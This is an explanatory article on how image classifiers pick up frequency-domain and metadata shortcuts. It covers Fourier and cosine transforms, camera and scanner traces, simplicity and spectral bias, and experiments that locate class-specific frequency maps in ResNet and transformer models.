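# Frequency and metadata shortcuts in image classifiers

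## What a classifier receives: pixels, frequencies and file data

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The program receives the picture as a grid of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel, usually between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Because the network receives only the grid, it can label a picture of a cat correctly by using something other than the cat, such as a faint pattern running through the whole grid or a trace that the camera left in the values. Researchers call such cues shortcuts.

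### Training, and why any predictive cue will do

Engineers train a classifier on labelled images. The network produces a probability for every label, a formula turns the mismatch with the correct label into a single error figure, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that figure. These steps repeat with further batches of images for many thousands of rounds. The usual error figure is the cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The error is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

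That figure does not depend on how the network arrived at its probability. Suppose a training set holds 500 cats and 500 dogs, and 480 of the cat pictures but only 20 of the dog pictures went through a phone app that sharpens them. A rule that labels every sharpened picture a cat and every other picture a dog gets 96% of the set right. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a model exploits a predictive cue whether or not the cue fits the intended task, because the objective is only to lower the error.

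The standard definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Engineers normally split one collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the rest. A rule that only memorised the training images will fail this test, but a shortcut will pass because the held-back images came from the same source and contain the cue it relies on. Distinguishing a shortcut from the intended solution requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses images that differ systematically from the training images.

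In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images that kept this arrangement but did no better than random guessing on images that broke it, because it had learned to use location and had learned nothing useful about shape. At least three rules would have fitted the training data (shape, location, or a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data indicated which one the network's makers intended. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

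Geirhos and colleagues apply the word "shortcut" to the rule and "shortcut feature" to the cue that the rule uses. With images, the cue is mostly what matters, so "shortcut" can also mean a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Such a cue can fail when conditions change. Grass is a shortcut for "cow" if nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass. Collecting more pictures may not help, because the cows in those will usually be standing on grass too. They also mention subtler cues that take some mathematics to describe, including high-frequency patterns that people can hardly see.

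### An image as a sum of waves

A grid of pixels is one way to write an image down. The Fourier transform gives another. It rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, each a set of smooth light and dark stripes with a certain fineness and a certain direction. One such wave is a frequency component. For an image $f$ that is $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, *Fourier transform*, an online course page on image processing, defines the discrete version as

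$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{W-1} \sum_{y=0}^{H-1} f(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(ux/W \,+\, vy/H)}$$

which may look worse than it is. Here $x$ and $y$ give a pixel's position, and $u$ and $v$ count how many cycles the wave completes along each side of the image. The exponential is a compact way to carry a cosine and a sine together ($i$ is the square root of −1). For each wave, the formula multiplies the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. If the brightness rises and falls in step with the wave, the products pile up into a large number. If it doesn't, they cancel.

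The result for each wave is a complex number, which holds two facts. The amplitude, $\sqrt{\mathrm{Re}^2 + \mathrm{Im}^2}$, is how strong the wave is. The phase, the angle of the complex number, is where its crests lie. A matching formula runs the other way and rebuilds the image:

$$f(x,y) = \frac{1}{WH} \sum_{u,\,v} F(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i\,(ux/W \,+\, vy/H)}$$

The round trip loses nothing. Pixels and frequencies are two descriptions of the same image.

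A row of eight pixels with grey levels 100, 140, 100, 140, 100, 140, 100, 140 shows how the transform works. In one dimension the formula is $F(k) = \sum_n f(n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,kn/8}$, for $k$ from 0 to 7. Six of the eight results are zero. $F(0)$ is the sum of the pixels, 960, and dividing it by 8 gives the average grey level, 120. $F(4)$ measures the wave that completes four cycles in eight pixels, which is the finest stripe pattern the row can hold. Its value is −160, and dividing by 8 gives −20, so the wave has a strength of 20. The row is therefore a constant grey level of 120 plus a wave that alternates between −20 and +20.

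If the row shifts by one pixel so that it starts with 140, $F(4)$ becomes +160. The amplitude stays the same, but the phase changes by half a cycle. Shifting any image likewise changes the phases but none of the amplitudes, as long as pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.

### Low and high frequencies, phase, and filtering

Low frequencies are broad, slow changes of brightness, and high frequencies are rapid ones. In the course page's photograph of a squirrel, the smooth grey background is a low-frequency area and the hairs of the tail are a high-frequency one. *Image Processing II*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University (Nayar, 2022), includes a picture that combines the low frequencies of a portrait of Marilyn Monroe with the high frequencies of a portrait of Albert Einstein. People see mostly Einstein from close up but Monroe from across the room, because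 at that distance the eye's optics blur the fine detail.

Nayar also tests whether amplitude or phase matters more to a human viewer. Keeping all the amplitudes of the Monroe portrait but setting every phase to zero makes it unrecognisable. When he instead keeps the phases and swaps in amplitudes averaged over many natural images, Monroe is still easy to recognise. These tests concern only human recognition, and a classifier can still use amplitudes if they differ systematically between classes of images.

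Filtering an image means transforming it into frequency components, weakening or deleting some of them, and transforming the result back. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and produces a blurred picture. A high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies, so flat regions vanish and edges remain. In the eight-pixel row, deleting $F(4)$ leaves a uniform 120, and deleting $F(0)$ leaves values that alternate between −20 and +20. A filter with an abrupt cut-off can also add artefacts, such as the block-like ones Nayar points out in an image after a very harsh low-pass filter. When a researcher tests a classifier on filtered images, a drop in accuracy may therefore be partly due to these artefacts and not only to the removed frequencies.

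A classifier can respond to a frequency without computing a Fourier transform. Many image networks use convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Convolving the pixels with a grid is equivalent to multiplying each frequency component by a factor, so the grid strengthens some components and weakens others across the whole image. For example, a grid that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour is a crude detector of fine stripes, because it gives zero on a uniform row and swings between +40 and −40 on the alternating row.

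### A frequency component has no location

Each wave in the sum runs from one edge of the image to the other. In the eight-pixel row, halving $F(4)$ from −160 to −80 changes all eight pixels, which become 110, 130, 110, 130 and so on. Brightening only the third pixel in the original row, from 100 to 108, changes all eight frequency values: $F(0)$ rises to 968, $F(4)$ goes to −152, and the six that were zero now each have an amplitude of 8. *MorphFlow* (2023), a paper on measuring motion in images of concrete under load, states that a small local change anywhere in an image changes its Fourier transform everywhere.

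The Fourier transform represents a feature in one place by combining many waves that reinforce one another there and cancel elsewhere. A single bright dot needs every frequency at equal strength. *Wavelet transforms versus Fourier transforms* describes this as the one drawback of sines and cosines, because representing something local with waves that extend everywhere takes "extreme cancellation". The dot's location depends on how the phases of all the waves line up, so it can't be read from any single component.

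Each frequency component therefore spans the whole image, though the source of its strength may be in one place. A zebra on a plain lawn, for example, raises the amplitude at the frequency of its stripes, which are only on the zebra. But the amplitude alone isn't enough to tell whether it came from a zebra in the corner or a weak ripple across the whole picture. Fine edges and noise are also hard to tell apart once an image is converted to frequencies, as *MorphFlow* notes. Engineers who need to know both location and frequency often use wavelets, which are short bursts of wave that fade out after a few pixels. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), wavelets give a joint sense of where a pattern is and how fine it is.

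### The cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform is a close relative that does without complex numbers. In one dimension, for a row of $N$ pixels, its usual form is

$$C(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} f(n) \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{N}\left(n + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right)$$

and for a grid the same operation runs along the rows and then the columns. Each component is an ordinary positive or negative number. There is no separate phase: a wave can turn upside down but cannot slide sideways. The price is that a pattern which is a single wave for the Fourier transform may need several cosines. The alternation in the eight-pixel row splits over four of them, with about 82% of its energy (the sum of the squares) in the finest.

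Jagersand, in *Intro to image transforms*, lists compression as the main use of the cosine transform, and JPEG is the most familiar example. JPEG divides the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and transforms each one separately, so each component covers only one block.

### Data beside the pixels, and traces in them

Metadata is information about an image other than its pixels, such as the camera model, the compression setting, the dimensions, the file name or the hospital it came from. In photographs, much of it is stored in EXIF (Exchangeable Image File Format) tags, which the camera writes into the file when it takes the picture. Typical tags record the camera's make and model, the exposure time, the aperture, the light sensitivity and the focal length. Many pictures lose their tags before they reach a website. Stojnić and colleagues worked with Re-LAION-2B, a collection of billions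 of captioned web images, of which about 40 million have EXIF tags.

Hospitals use a different format, DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file contains a header followed by the image. The header is a long list of fields that can include the patient's age and sex, the maker of the scanner, the name of the institution and the physical distance between pixels.

Software that prepares images for a classifier usually decodes the pixels and discards the rest of the file, including the header. But many of the properties recorded in the header also affect the pixel values. Each lens blurs the image in its own way, each sensor adds its own noise, and sharpening or compression alters fine detail. Stojnić and colleagues call these effects metadata traces. They divide the attributes that cause them into acquisition attributes, such as camera model and focal length, and processing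 attributes, such as compression, resizing and sharpening. Deleting the EXIF tags, or changing the camera tag to name another model, leaves the pixels and therefore the traces unchanged.

### Three places for the same cue

If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital in a chest X-ray dataset than at the others, a classifier can use the source of an image to help predict the disease. Information about the source might be in the image's pixels, its frequencies or the file data.

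A shortcut may be a visible mark. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and it predicted pneumonia partly from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The source tag printed on some horse photographs in an older benchmark is a similar cue. Such a mark occupies only a few pixels, so a person can locate it and cover it with a grey patch.

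If the hospital instead has no token but its scanner sharpens every image slightly, the high frequencies become slightly stronger across the whole image, including lung, bone and empty background. Covering one patch of the image won't remove this change. A filter can weaken it, but will also weaken any anatomy that shares those frequencies. A radiologist may see nothing odd in the film. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between shortcuts that someone has added visibly, such as colour patches or text, which are easy to identify, and shortcuts implicit in the data, which are difficult to identify.

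Finally, the hospital's name might appear only in the DICOM header. It would predict pneumonia just as well from there, but a classifier that receives only pixels has no access to it, and deleting the field doesn't change the image. The name becomes a usable cue only if the software feeds the field to the model or processes the pixels differently depending on its value.

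## Why training picks up faint patterns spread over an image

A wave that changes each pixel by at most one grey level is hard to notice in a busy picture, because the picture varies by far more than that. A classifier can still detect the wave almost without error by adding up a tiny amount of evidence from every pixel.

### A template matched to a faint wave

Suppose that every cat picture in a training set contains the same faint wave and no dog picture does. At pixel $n$ the wave adds $A\cos\theta_n$, where $A$ is its amplitude in grey levels and $\theta_n$ is the point it has reached in its cycle. Everything else in the pictures varies at random around a constant grey, independently from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation (a typical spread) of $s$. A template for the wave is a grid of weights with the same crests and troughs. Its response to an image $f$ of $N$ pixels is

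$$R = \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(n)\cos\theta_n$$

The Fourier transform does this same multiply-and-add, and a single unit of a neural network can do it too. The constant grey cancels because the template's weights add up to zero.

In a cat picture the wave adds $\sum A\cos^2\theta_n = AN/2$ to the response, since a squared cosine averages one half over whole cycles. The random variation adds nothing on average but spreads the responses out. The variances of independent terms add, so the standard deviation of $R$ is $s\sqrt{N/2}$. The separation between cats and dogs, in standard deviations, is therefore

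$$d = \frac{AN/2}{s\sqrt{N/2}} = \frac{A}{s}\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}$$

For a wave with an amplitude of one grey level in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, with $s = 10$, $N$ is 50,176 and $d$ is about 15.8. If the variation follows a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two groups misclassifies about one image in $10^{15}$. A single pixel on a crest separates the groups by only 0.1 standard deviations. Adding pixels helps because the signal grows in proportion to $N$, while the noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the same wave gives a separation of 2.3, and the cut-off is right about 87% of the time.

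A visible mark would have to be fairly strong to do as well. A square of 10 by 10 pixels would have to be about 16 grey levels brighter than its surroundings to reach 15.8 in the larger image, and a person could probably spot that difference.

Training has to find the template first, but this can take little data. Suppose the set has 500 cats and 500 dogs, and the classifier is linear (one weighted sum of the pixels) with weights that start at zero. The first training step on the whole set makes the weights proportional to the average cat picture minus the average dog picture. In that difference, the wave keeps its amplitude of 1, while the random variation shrinks from 10 to about 0.63. The difference is still noisy, but using it as a template separates new cat pictures from new dog pictures by about 11.8 standard deviations.

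### When the phase varies or the pixels are correlated

Both assumptions behind these figures fail for real pictures. The first is that the wave has the same phase in every picture. If the phase varies at random, the template's response is positive in some cat pictures and negative in others, and averages zero. The wave also vanishes from the average cat picture, so the first training step no longer picks it up. Cropping the training images at random positions, a common practice, has the same effect even if the camera or software always puts the wave in the same place.

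A classifier can get around this by using two templates a quarter of a cycle apart, squaring their responses and adding them. The square root of that sum is close to 15.8 standard deviations when the wave is present, and noise alone takes it above 4 only about three times in 10,000. The cue remains nearly as reliable, but the classifier now needs a nonlinear rule to detect it.

The second assumption, that pixels vary independently, fails for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) cites earlier findings that the power (squared amplitude) of natural images falls off roughly as one over the square of the frequency. Only variation at the template's own frequency affects it, so $s$ must be replaced by $s_k$, which is large for broad waves and small for fine ones. Under that power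 law, $s_k$ at 64 cycles per image is a sixteenth of its value at 4 cycles, so a faint wave of the same amplitude is sixteen times easier to separate at 64 cycles.

An $s$ of 10 is also low for whole photographs, where 50 is more typical. At 50, the formula for independent pixels gives a separation of only 3.2. Most of the variation in a photograph is at low frequencies, so the separation will be larger than 3.2 for a fine wave and much smaller for a broad one.

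### Simplicity bias

A network that can detect the wave may not use it, since the cat also predicts the label. Standard training tends to find simple rules first, or only simple rules, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from one feature. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. In what the paper calls a 5-slab feature, the two classes occupy five alternating stretches of the number line, so the rule has to switch between classes four times.

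Shah and colleagues built datasets of 50 numbers per example, in which one number was a simple feature and the other 49 were complex features called 5-slabs, each enough on its own to predict the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled one kind across examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference. A network trained with 249 complex features and one simple feature behaved the same way. When the simple feature was removed from the data, networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so those were not too hard to learn.

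The networks used only the simple feature even when it was 95% predictive and several 7-slab features were each 100% predictive, and they scored about 95% on test data. Searching over learning rates and other training settings didn't help. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, that training leaves the weights on the complex feature close to their random starting values.

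Their most realistic images were composites with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which trains on images altered to fool the model, made the networks use the complex features.

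Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens in ordinary datasets, where nobody can list the features or count their pieces. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) similarly note that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial data, because features are easier to define there. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that there is also no agreed meaning of "simple". One of the rival accounts it cites measures a feature's simplicity by how easily a linear classifier can read it from the network before training.

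A faint wave with a fixed phase is about as simple as a cue can be, measured by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, because one weighted sum and one threshold are enough to detect it. If the phase varies, the boundary becomes a circle in the plane of the two template responses, and approximating a circle takes many straight pieces. That makes the cue more complex, though probably still simpler than the outline of a cat in any pose.

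### How predictive a cue is, and how easily a network learns it

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature that earlier work often conflated. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, defined as the probability that the feature $z$ has the same sign as the label $y$, which is +1 or −1. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

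They varied availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies the feature's contribution to the input by a factor, which can represent a stronger signal or the same signal repeated in more places. Nesting passes the feature through layers of a random network, so that recovering it takes more steps. The faint wave is amplified by repetition, because its tiny change of one grey level recurs over 50,176 pixels.

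Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets that each had a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut feature that was at most as predictive but more available. Because the two features were correlated, some use of the shortcut was justified, so they compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted only the excess as bias. Networks could prefer the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew as the networks got deeper. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks found the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks.

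Hermann and colleagues also ran a test with images. Each 224 by 224 pixel picture contained a square and a larger circle, and the colours of both indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, relied too much on the circle, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why classifiers often use the background instead of a smaller object in front of it. By extension, classifiers may also favour a camera trace, because it covers the whole picture. However, the study did not test this kind of cue, and a faint trace gives only a weak signal at each pixel.

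A shortcut's availability (how easily a model learns it) and its correlation with the true label may also be harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose with this correlation. A camera trace found in 99% of one class may therefore be both easier to learn and more useful than the same trace found in 70%.

### Spectral bias concerns the function, not the picture

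Spectral bias concerns how fast a network's output changes as its input changes, not which image frequencies a classifier relies on. A classifier is a function from images to scores, and this function has frequencies of its own. Its frequency is low if the score changes gradually as the image changes, and high if the score swings up and down under small changes.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, showed the bias in an experiment without images. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units on 200 points from a curve, which was the sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over the interval. The network fitted the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Random changes to the trained network's weights also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones.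 Networks learn fast waves later partly because a rapidly varying function needs large weights, which build up only gradually during training.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller theory for very wide networks. The theory splits the function into patterns that the network learns at different speeds. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the network learns the smoother patterns first.

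Two rules for the row of eight pixels from the previous section show why the two kinds of frequency need separate names. The first rule gives a score equal to the strength of the finest stripe pattern, which is the highest image frequency. It is a very smooth function, because the score rises in a straight line as the stripes get stronger. The second rule answers "cat" if the average grey level is an even number and "dog" if it is odd. It uses only the lowest image frequency, but its answer flips every time the picture brightens by one level. Spectral bias favours the stripe rule because it is the smoother function, even though it uses the higher image frequency.

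So the bias does not protect against fine-grained shortcuts. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) draws the same distinction, using the terms input frequency and response frequency. In practice the two are related through the data. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured spectral bias in real image classifiers and found that it is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. But using images built so that another band distinguishes the classes, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues found that networks learn the most distinctive band first, even if it is the highest.

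### Early experiments with filtered images

Jo and Bengio were among the first to measure how far image classifiers depend on frequency statistics. They made two altered copies of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They applied a low-pass filter to one copy and deleted a random tenth of the frequency components from the other, the same ones in every image. Judging by their sample pictures, the objects stayed recognisable. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version, including the original, and tested each network on all three. The table gives the percentage of test images each network got wrong.

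| Training images | Original test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 |
| Low-pass | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 |
| All three combined | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 |

The network trained on randomly filtered images had the largest gap, 28 percentage points. A deeper version with 92 layers had almost the same gap. On SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers, the gaps were smaller, at most about 8 points.

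Lost information can't explain much of this, because a network trained on low-pass images gets only 7% of them wrong. The networks must have depended on frequency content that the label doesn't require. This doesn't show that any one frequency component worked as a shortcut, and the filters also add artefacts that were absent from the training images. Training on all three versions together closed most of the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that it taught the networks anything about objects, and thought another alteration might well produce a new gap.

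Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight test images for which ResNet-18 correctly labelled the original and the high-frequency part, which people can barely see, but mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original. They picked these eight as illustrations, so the images show that such cases exist but not how common they are. They distinguish the use of high-frequency patterns from overfitting (memorising details of particular training images), because such patterns can carry over to the test images.

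Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that networks learned low frequencies first. They suspected that the data was the reason, since people had chosen the labels by looking at the visible content. To check, they trained some networks on only the low frequencies and others on only the high frequencies, then tested them all on original images. The low-frequency networks scored between 62% and 77%, and the high-frequency networks between 9% and 20%, where guessing would give 10%. The researchers concluded that low frequencies generalise better. But the high-frequency networks had never seen the strong low frequencies in the test images, so their low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar input.

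In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) applied the same filter to training and test images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The filter left only high frequencies, so faint that the images had to be rescaled before anyone could see them, but networks still classified more than 50% of the images correctly. This is strong evidence that nearly invisible content can predict the label. Not all of this content is a shortcut, because it includes fine edges and fur that belong to the object.

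Yin and colleagues also added one wave at a time to test images and charted the error for each frequency. An ordinarily trained network made many errors for waves at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some of these waves reduced accuracy to below 30%. At 224 by 224 pixels, however, the strength used gives an amplitude of about 25 grey levels, which is not faint. Sensitivity to an added wave also doesn't prove that a network uses that frequency to recognise images, because the wave can disrupt a network that never used it.

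The remedies they tested mostly reduced one weakness while worsening another. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images raised accuracy on one kind of noisy test image from 54% to 83%, but lowered it from 82% to 57% on images with altered contrast, which is mostly a low-frequency change. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, did better, raising average accuracy on altered images from 77% to 86%. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried smoothing the weights in a network's first layer to make it respond less to fine detail. This gave some protection against images altered to fool the network, but the strongest setting lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86% to 63%.

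Low frequencies can also carry shortcuts, although these experiments suggested that they carry the meaning and that high frequencies carry the suspect cues. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue under a microscope, textiles and ground surfaces. Networks trained on these images relied mostly on a few low frequencies, although the higher ones predicted the label better. Deleting the lowest frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, the benchmark behind much of the earlier work, the same deletion raised accuracy by only 0.6%. Şirin and colleagues attribute the low-frequency cues to background features such as shading and camera effects.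 If they are right, a filter that removes fine detail would leave these shortcuts in place and delete the texture that the task depends on.

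## Frequency shortcuts found in trained classifiers

Filtering a whole test set can show that a network depends on fine or coarse detail, but not which frequencies it uses to recognise a particular class. *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper, proposed removing frequencies from the images of one class and recording which removals reduce the network's performance. It introduced the term "frequency shortcut" for a small set of frequency components that is enough for a network to assign a class. Much of the later evidence comes from the same group, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands.

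### Artificial images with one distinctive band

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues began with artificial images, whose frequency content they could control. They divided the spectrum of a 32 by 32 pixel image into four frequency bands and built four datasets with four classes each. In each dataset, one class used a single band, the lowest in the first dataset, the next lowest in the second, and so on. Two classes used the other three bands, and one of these also had a fixed pattern of eight frequencies that the researchers removed from the other three classes. The last class used all four bands.

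They trained ResNet-18 on each dataset and tracked its F1 score for each class over the first 500 training steps. (A high F1 score means the network finds most images of a class and seldom gives that label to other images.) The single-band class generally had the highest score early on in all four datasets, whichever band it used, and the class with the fixed pattern came second. Three other convolutional networks also learned the single-band class first.

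The researchers then deleted two of the four bands from the test images. For two of the networks, accuracy on the all-band class changed by only one percentage point. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues interpret this as a frequency shortcut, because the networks could ignore half of the spectrum that defined the class. However, the all-band class had only one more band than the most similar class. A rule that checks for that band and one other is sensible, since nothing in the images indicates that all four bands matter.

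### Comparing the average spectra of real classes

Photographs don't come in such tidy bands, so the researchers needed a way to compare the spectra of ordinary classes. Suppose that class $c$ has a set $X_c$ of images, and that $F_x(u,v)$ is the Fourier transform of image $x$. The average amplitude of the class at frequency $(u,v)$ is

$$E_c(u,v) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} |F_x(u,v)|$$

For each frequency, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues count how many other classes have a lower average, and subtract the number that have a higher one:

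$$\mathrm{ADCS}_c(u,v) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \mathrm{sign}\big(E_c(u,v) - E_{c'}(u,v)\big)$$

The accumulative difference of class-wise average spectrum (ADCS) ranges from −9 to +9 when there are ten classes. If zebra photographs have an average amplitude of 30 at some frequency, their ADCS at that frequency is +9 whether the other nine classes all average 10 or all average 29, because ADCS uses only the sign of each difference, not its size.

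They applied the metric to ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Zebra images had markedly more energy than the other classes at middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird images had less energy across almost the whole spectrum. The researchers then tested ResNet-18 on low-pass and high-pass versions of the images during its first 1,200 training steps. Zebra generally had the highest precision (the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it), and hummingbird generally had the highest true positive rate (the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly).

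The two classes with unusual spectra were also the ones the network learned quickly. This fits the simplicity bias described earlier, but there were only ten classes, and the researchers caution that the metric can't directly predict which class a network will learn first. A difference between two spectra is only a cue that a network could use, and finding out whether it does requires testing the trained network.

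### Dominant frequency maps

For that test, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues take a trained network and the images of one class, such as zebra. They delete one frequency component from all three colour channels and record how much the network's error rises. They repeat this separately for every component and rank the components by the rise. The highest-ranked few per cent form the class's dominant frequency map, a mask with a 1 for each component to keep and a 0 for each one to delete. The map is a simple kind of frequency attribution, which scores frequency components instead of image regions. The results of the 2022 method depended heavily on the order in which it removed frequencies, and deleting each component separately avoids this problem.

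Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues then filter every test image, whatever its class, to keep only the components in the zebra map. If the map keeps 5% of the spectrum, an image of 224 by 224 pixels retains about 2,500 of its 50,176 components. They see signs of a frequency shortcut when the network labels as "zebra" a high share of both the filtered zebra images (the true positive rate) and the other filtered images (the false positive rate).

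On images reduced to 5% of their frequencies, ResNet-18 recognised 80% of the zebras and labelled about 12% of the other images "zebra", compared with 96% and 0.2% on whole images. The reported rates imply 50 test images per class, so the network gave the label to 40 zebras and 53 other images. For container ships, the true positive rate was 54% and the false positive rate was 19%.

The researchers repeated the test on versions of ResNet-18 trained with three kinds of data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied. They used AutoAugment, mentioned earlier; AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image; and SIN, which replaces the textures of objects so that shape becomes a better guide than texture. Each network had its own maps. The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in per cent, with 5% of the frequencies kept.

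| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 |
| AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 |
| SIN | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 |

AutoAugment weakened both the zebra and the container ship shortcuts. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the container ship one. SIN removed both, but the network then classified nearly all the filtered Siamese cat images as Siamese cats, along with more than half of the other images. The researchers conclude that shortcuts can come from shape as well as texture, depending on which is easiest to learn from the training images.

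Larger networks did not avoid the problem. ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, recognised 54% of airliners and 70% of container ships from 5% of the frequencies, but only 16% of zebras. A vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, recognised 92% of container ships in images filtered with a map made for the SIN-trained ResNet-18. Some maps therefore transfer between kinds of network, which suggests that the cue is in the data.

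### Horses, tabby cats and fishing vessels

If networks rely on these cues, their accuracy should depend on whether new images contain them. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built a test set of ten classes, each related to one in ImageNet-10, with 70 images per class in seven styles such as cartoon, sculpture and sketch. Horses replaced zebras because they have nearly the same shape but no stripes. Tabby cats replaced Siamese cats, and fishing vessels replaced container ships. An answer counted as correct if it was the related ImageNet-10 label, such as "zebra" for a horse.

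The standard ResNet-18 gave that answer for 2 of the 70 horses, compared with its average of 37% over all ten classes. The versions trained with AutoAugment and SIN gave it for none. The researchers see this as evidence that the network had learned stripes and hardly anything about the animal's shape.

They also report that tabby cats and fishing vessels, which keep the shape or texture of the original class, scored above average. In their view, a shortcut that is still present in new images can give a false impression that a network generalises well. Their figures show above-average scores for fishing vessels in five of the six convolutional networks, but for tabby cats only in the SIN-trained network, at 49.1% against its average of 48.7%. The standard ResNet-18 recognised 27% of tabby cats, compared with its average of 37%.

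### Searching for sets of frequencies

Deleting one component at a time can miss a shortcut if several components carry the same information. Suppose a network recognises zebras from stripes at either 20 or 21 cycles per image. Deleting either component leaves the other, so the error hardly rises. Both components then get a low rank, although together they are enough to identify the class.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, describe a search that tests many components together. It first divides the spectrum of a 224 by 224 pixel image into large patches of 56 by 56 components, with some overlapping patches so that nothing is lost at the borders. It then draws 500 random subsets, each with 60% of the patches. For each subset, it filters a sample of training images to keep only those frequencies and computes the network's error for all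 classes in parallel. The subsets with the lowest error for a class go forward to the next stage.

The next stage draws new random subsets from inside the successful ones, using smaller patches. The patch width falls from 56 to 28, 14, 8, 4 and 2 components. Each of the six stages keeps 60% of the components it starts with, so the final subsets contain $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum. The best final subset for each class becomes its dominant frequency map.

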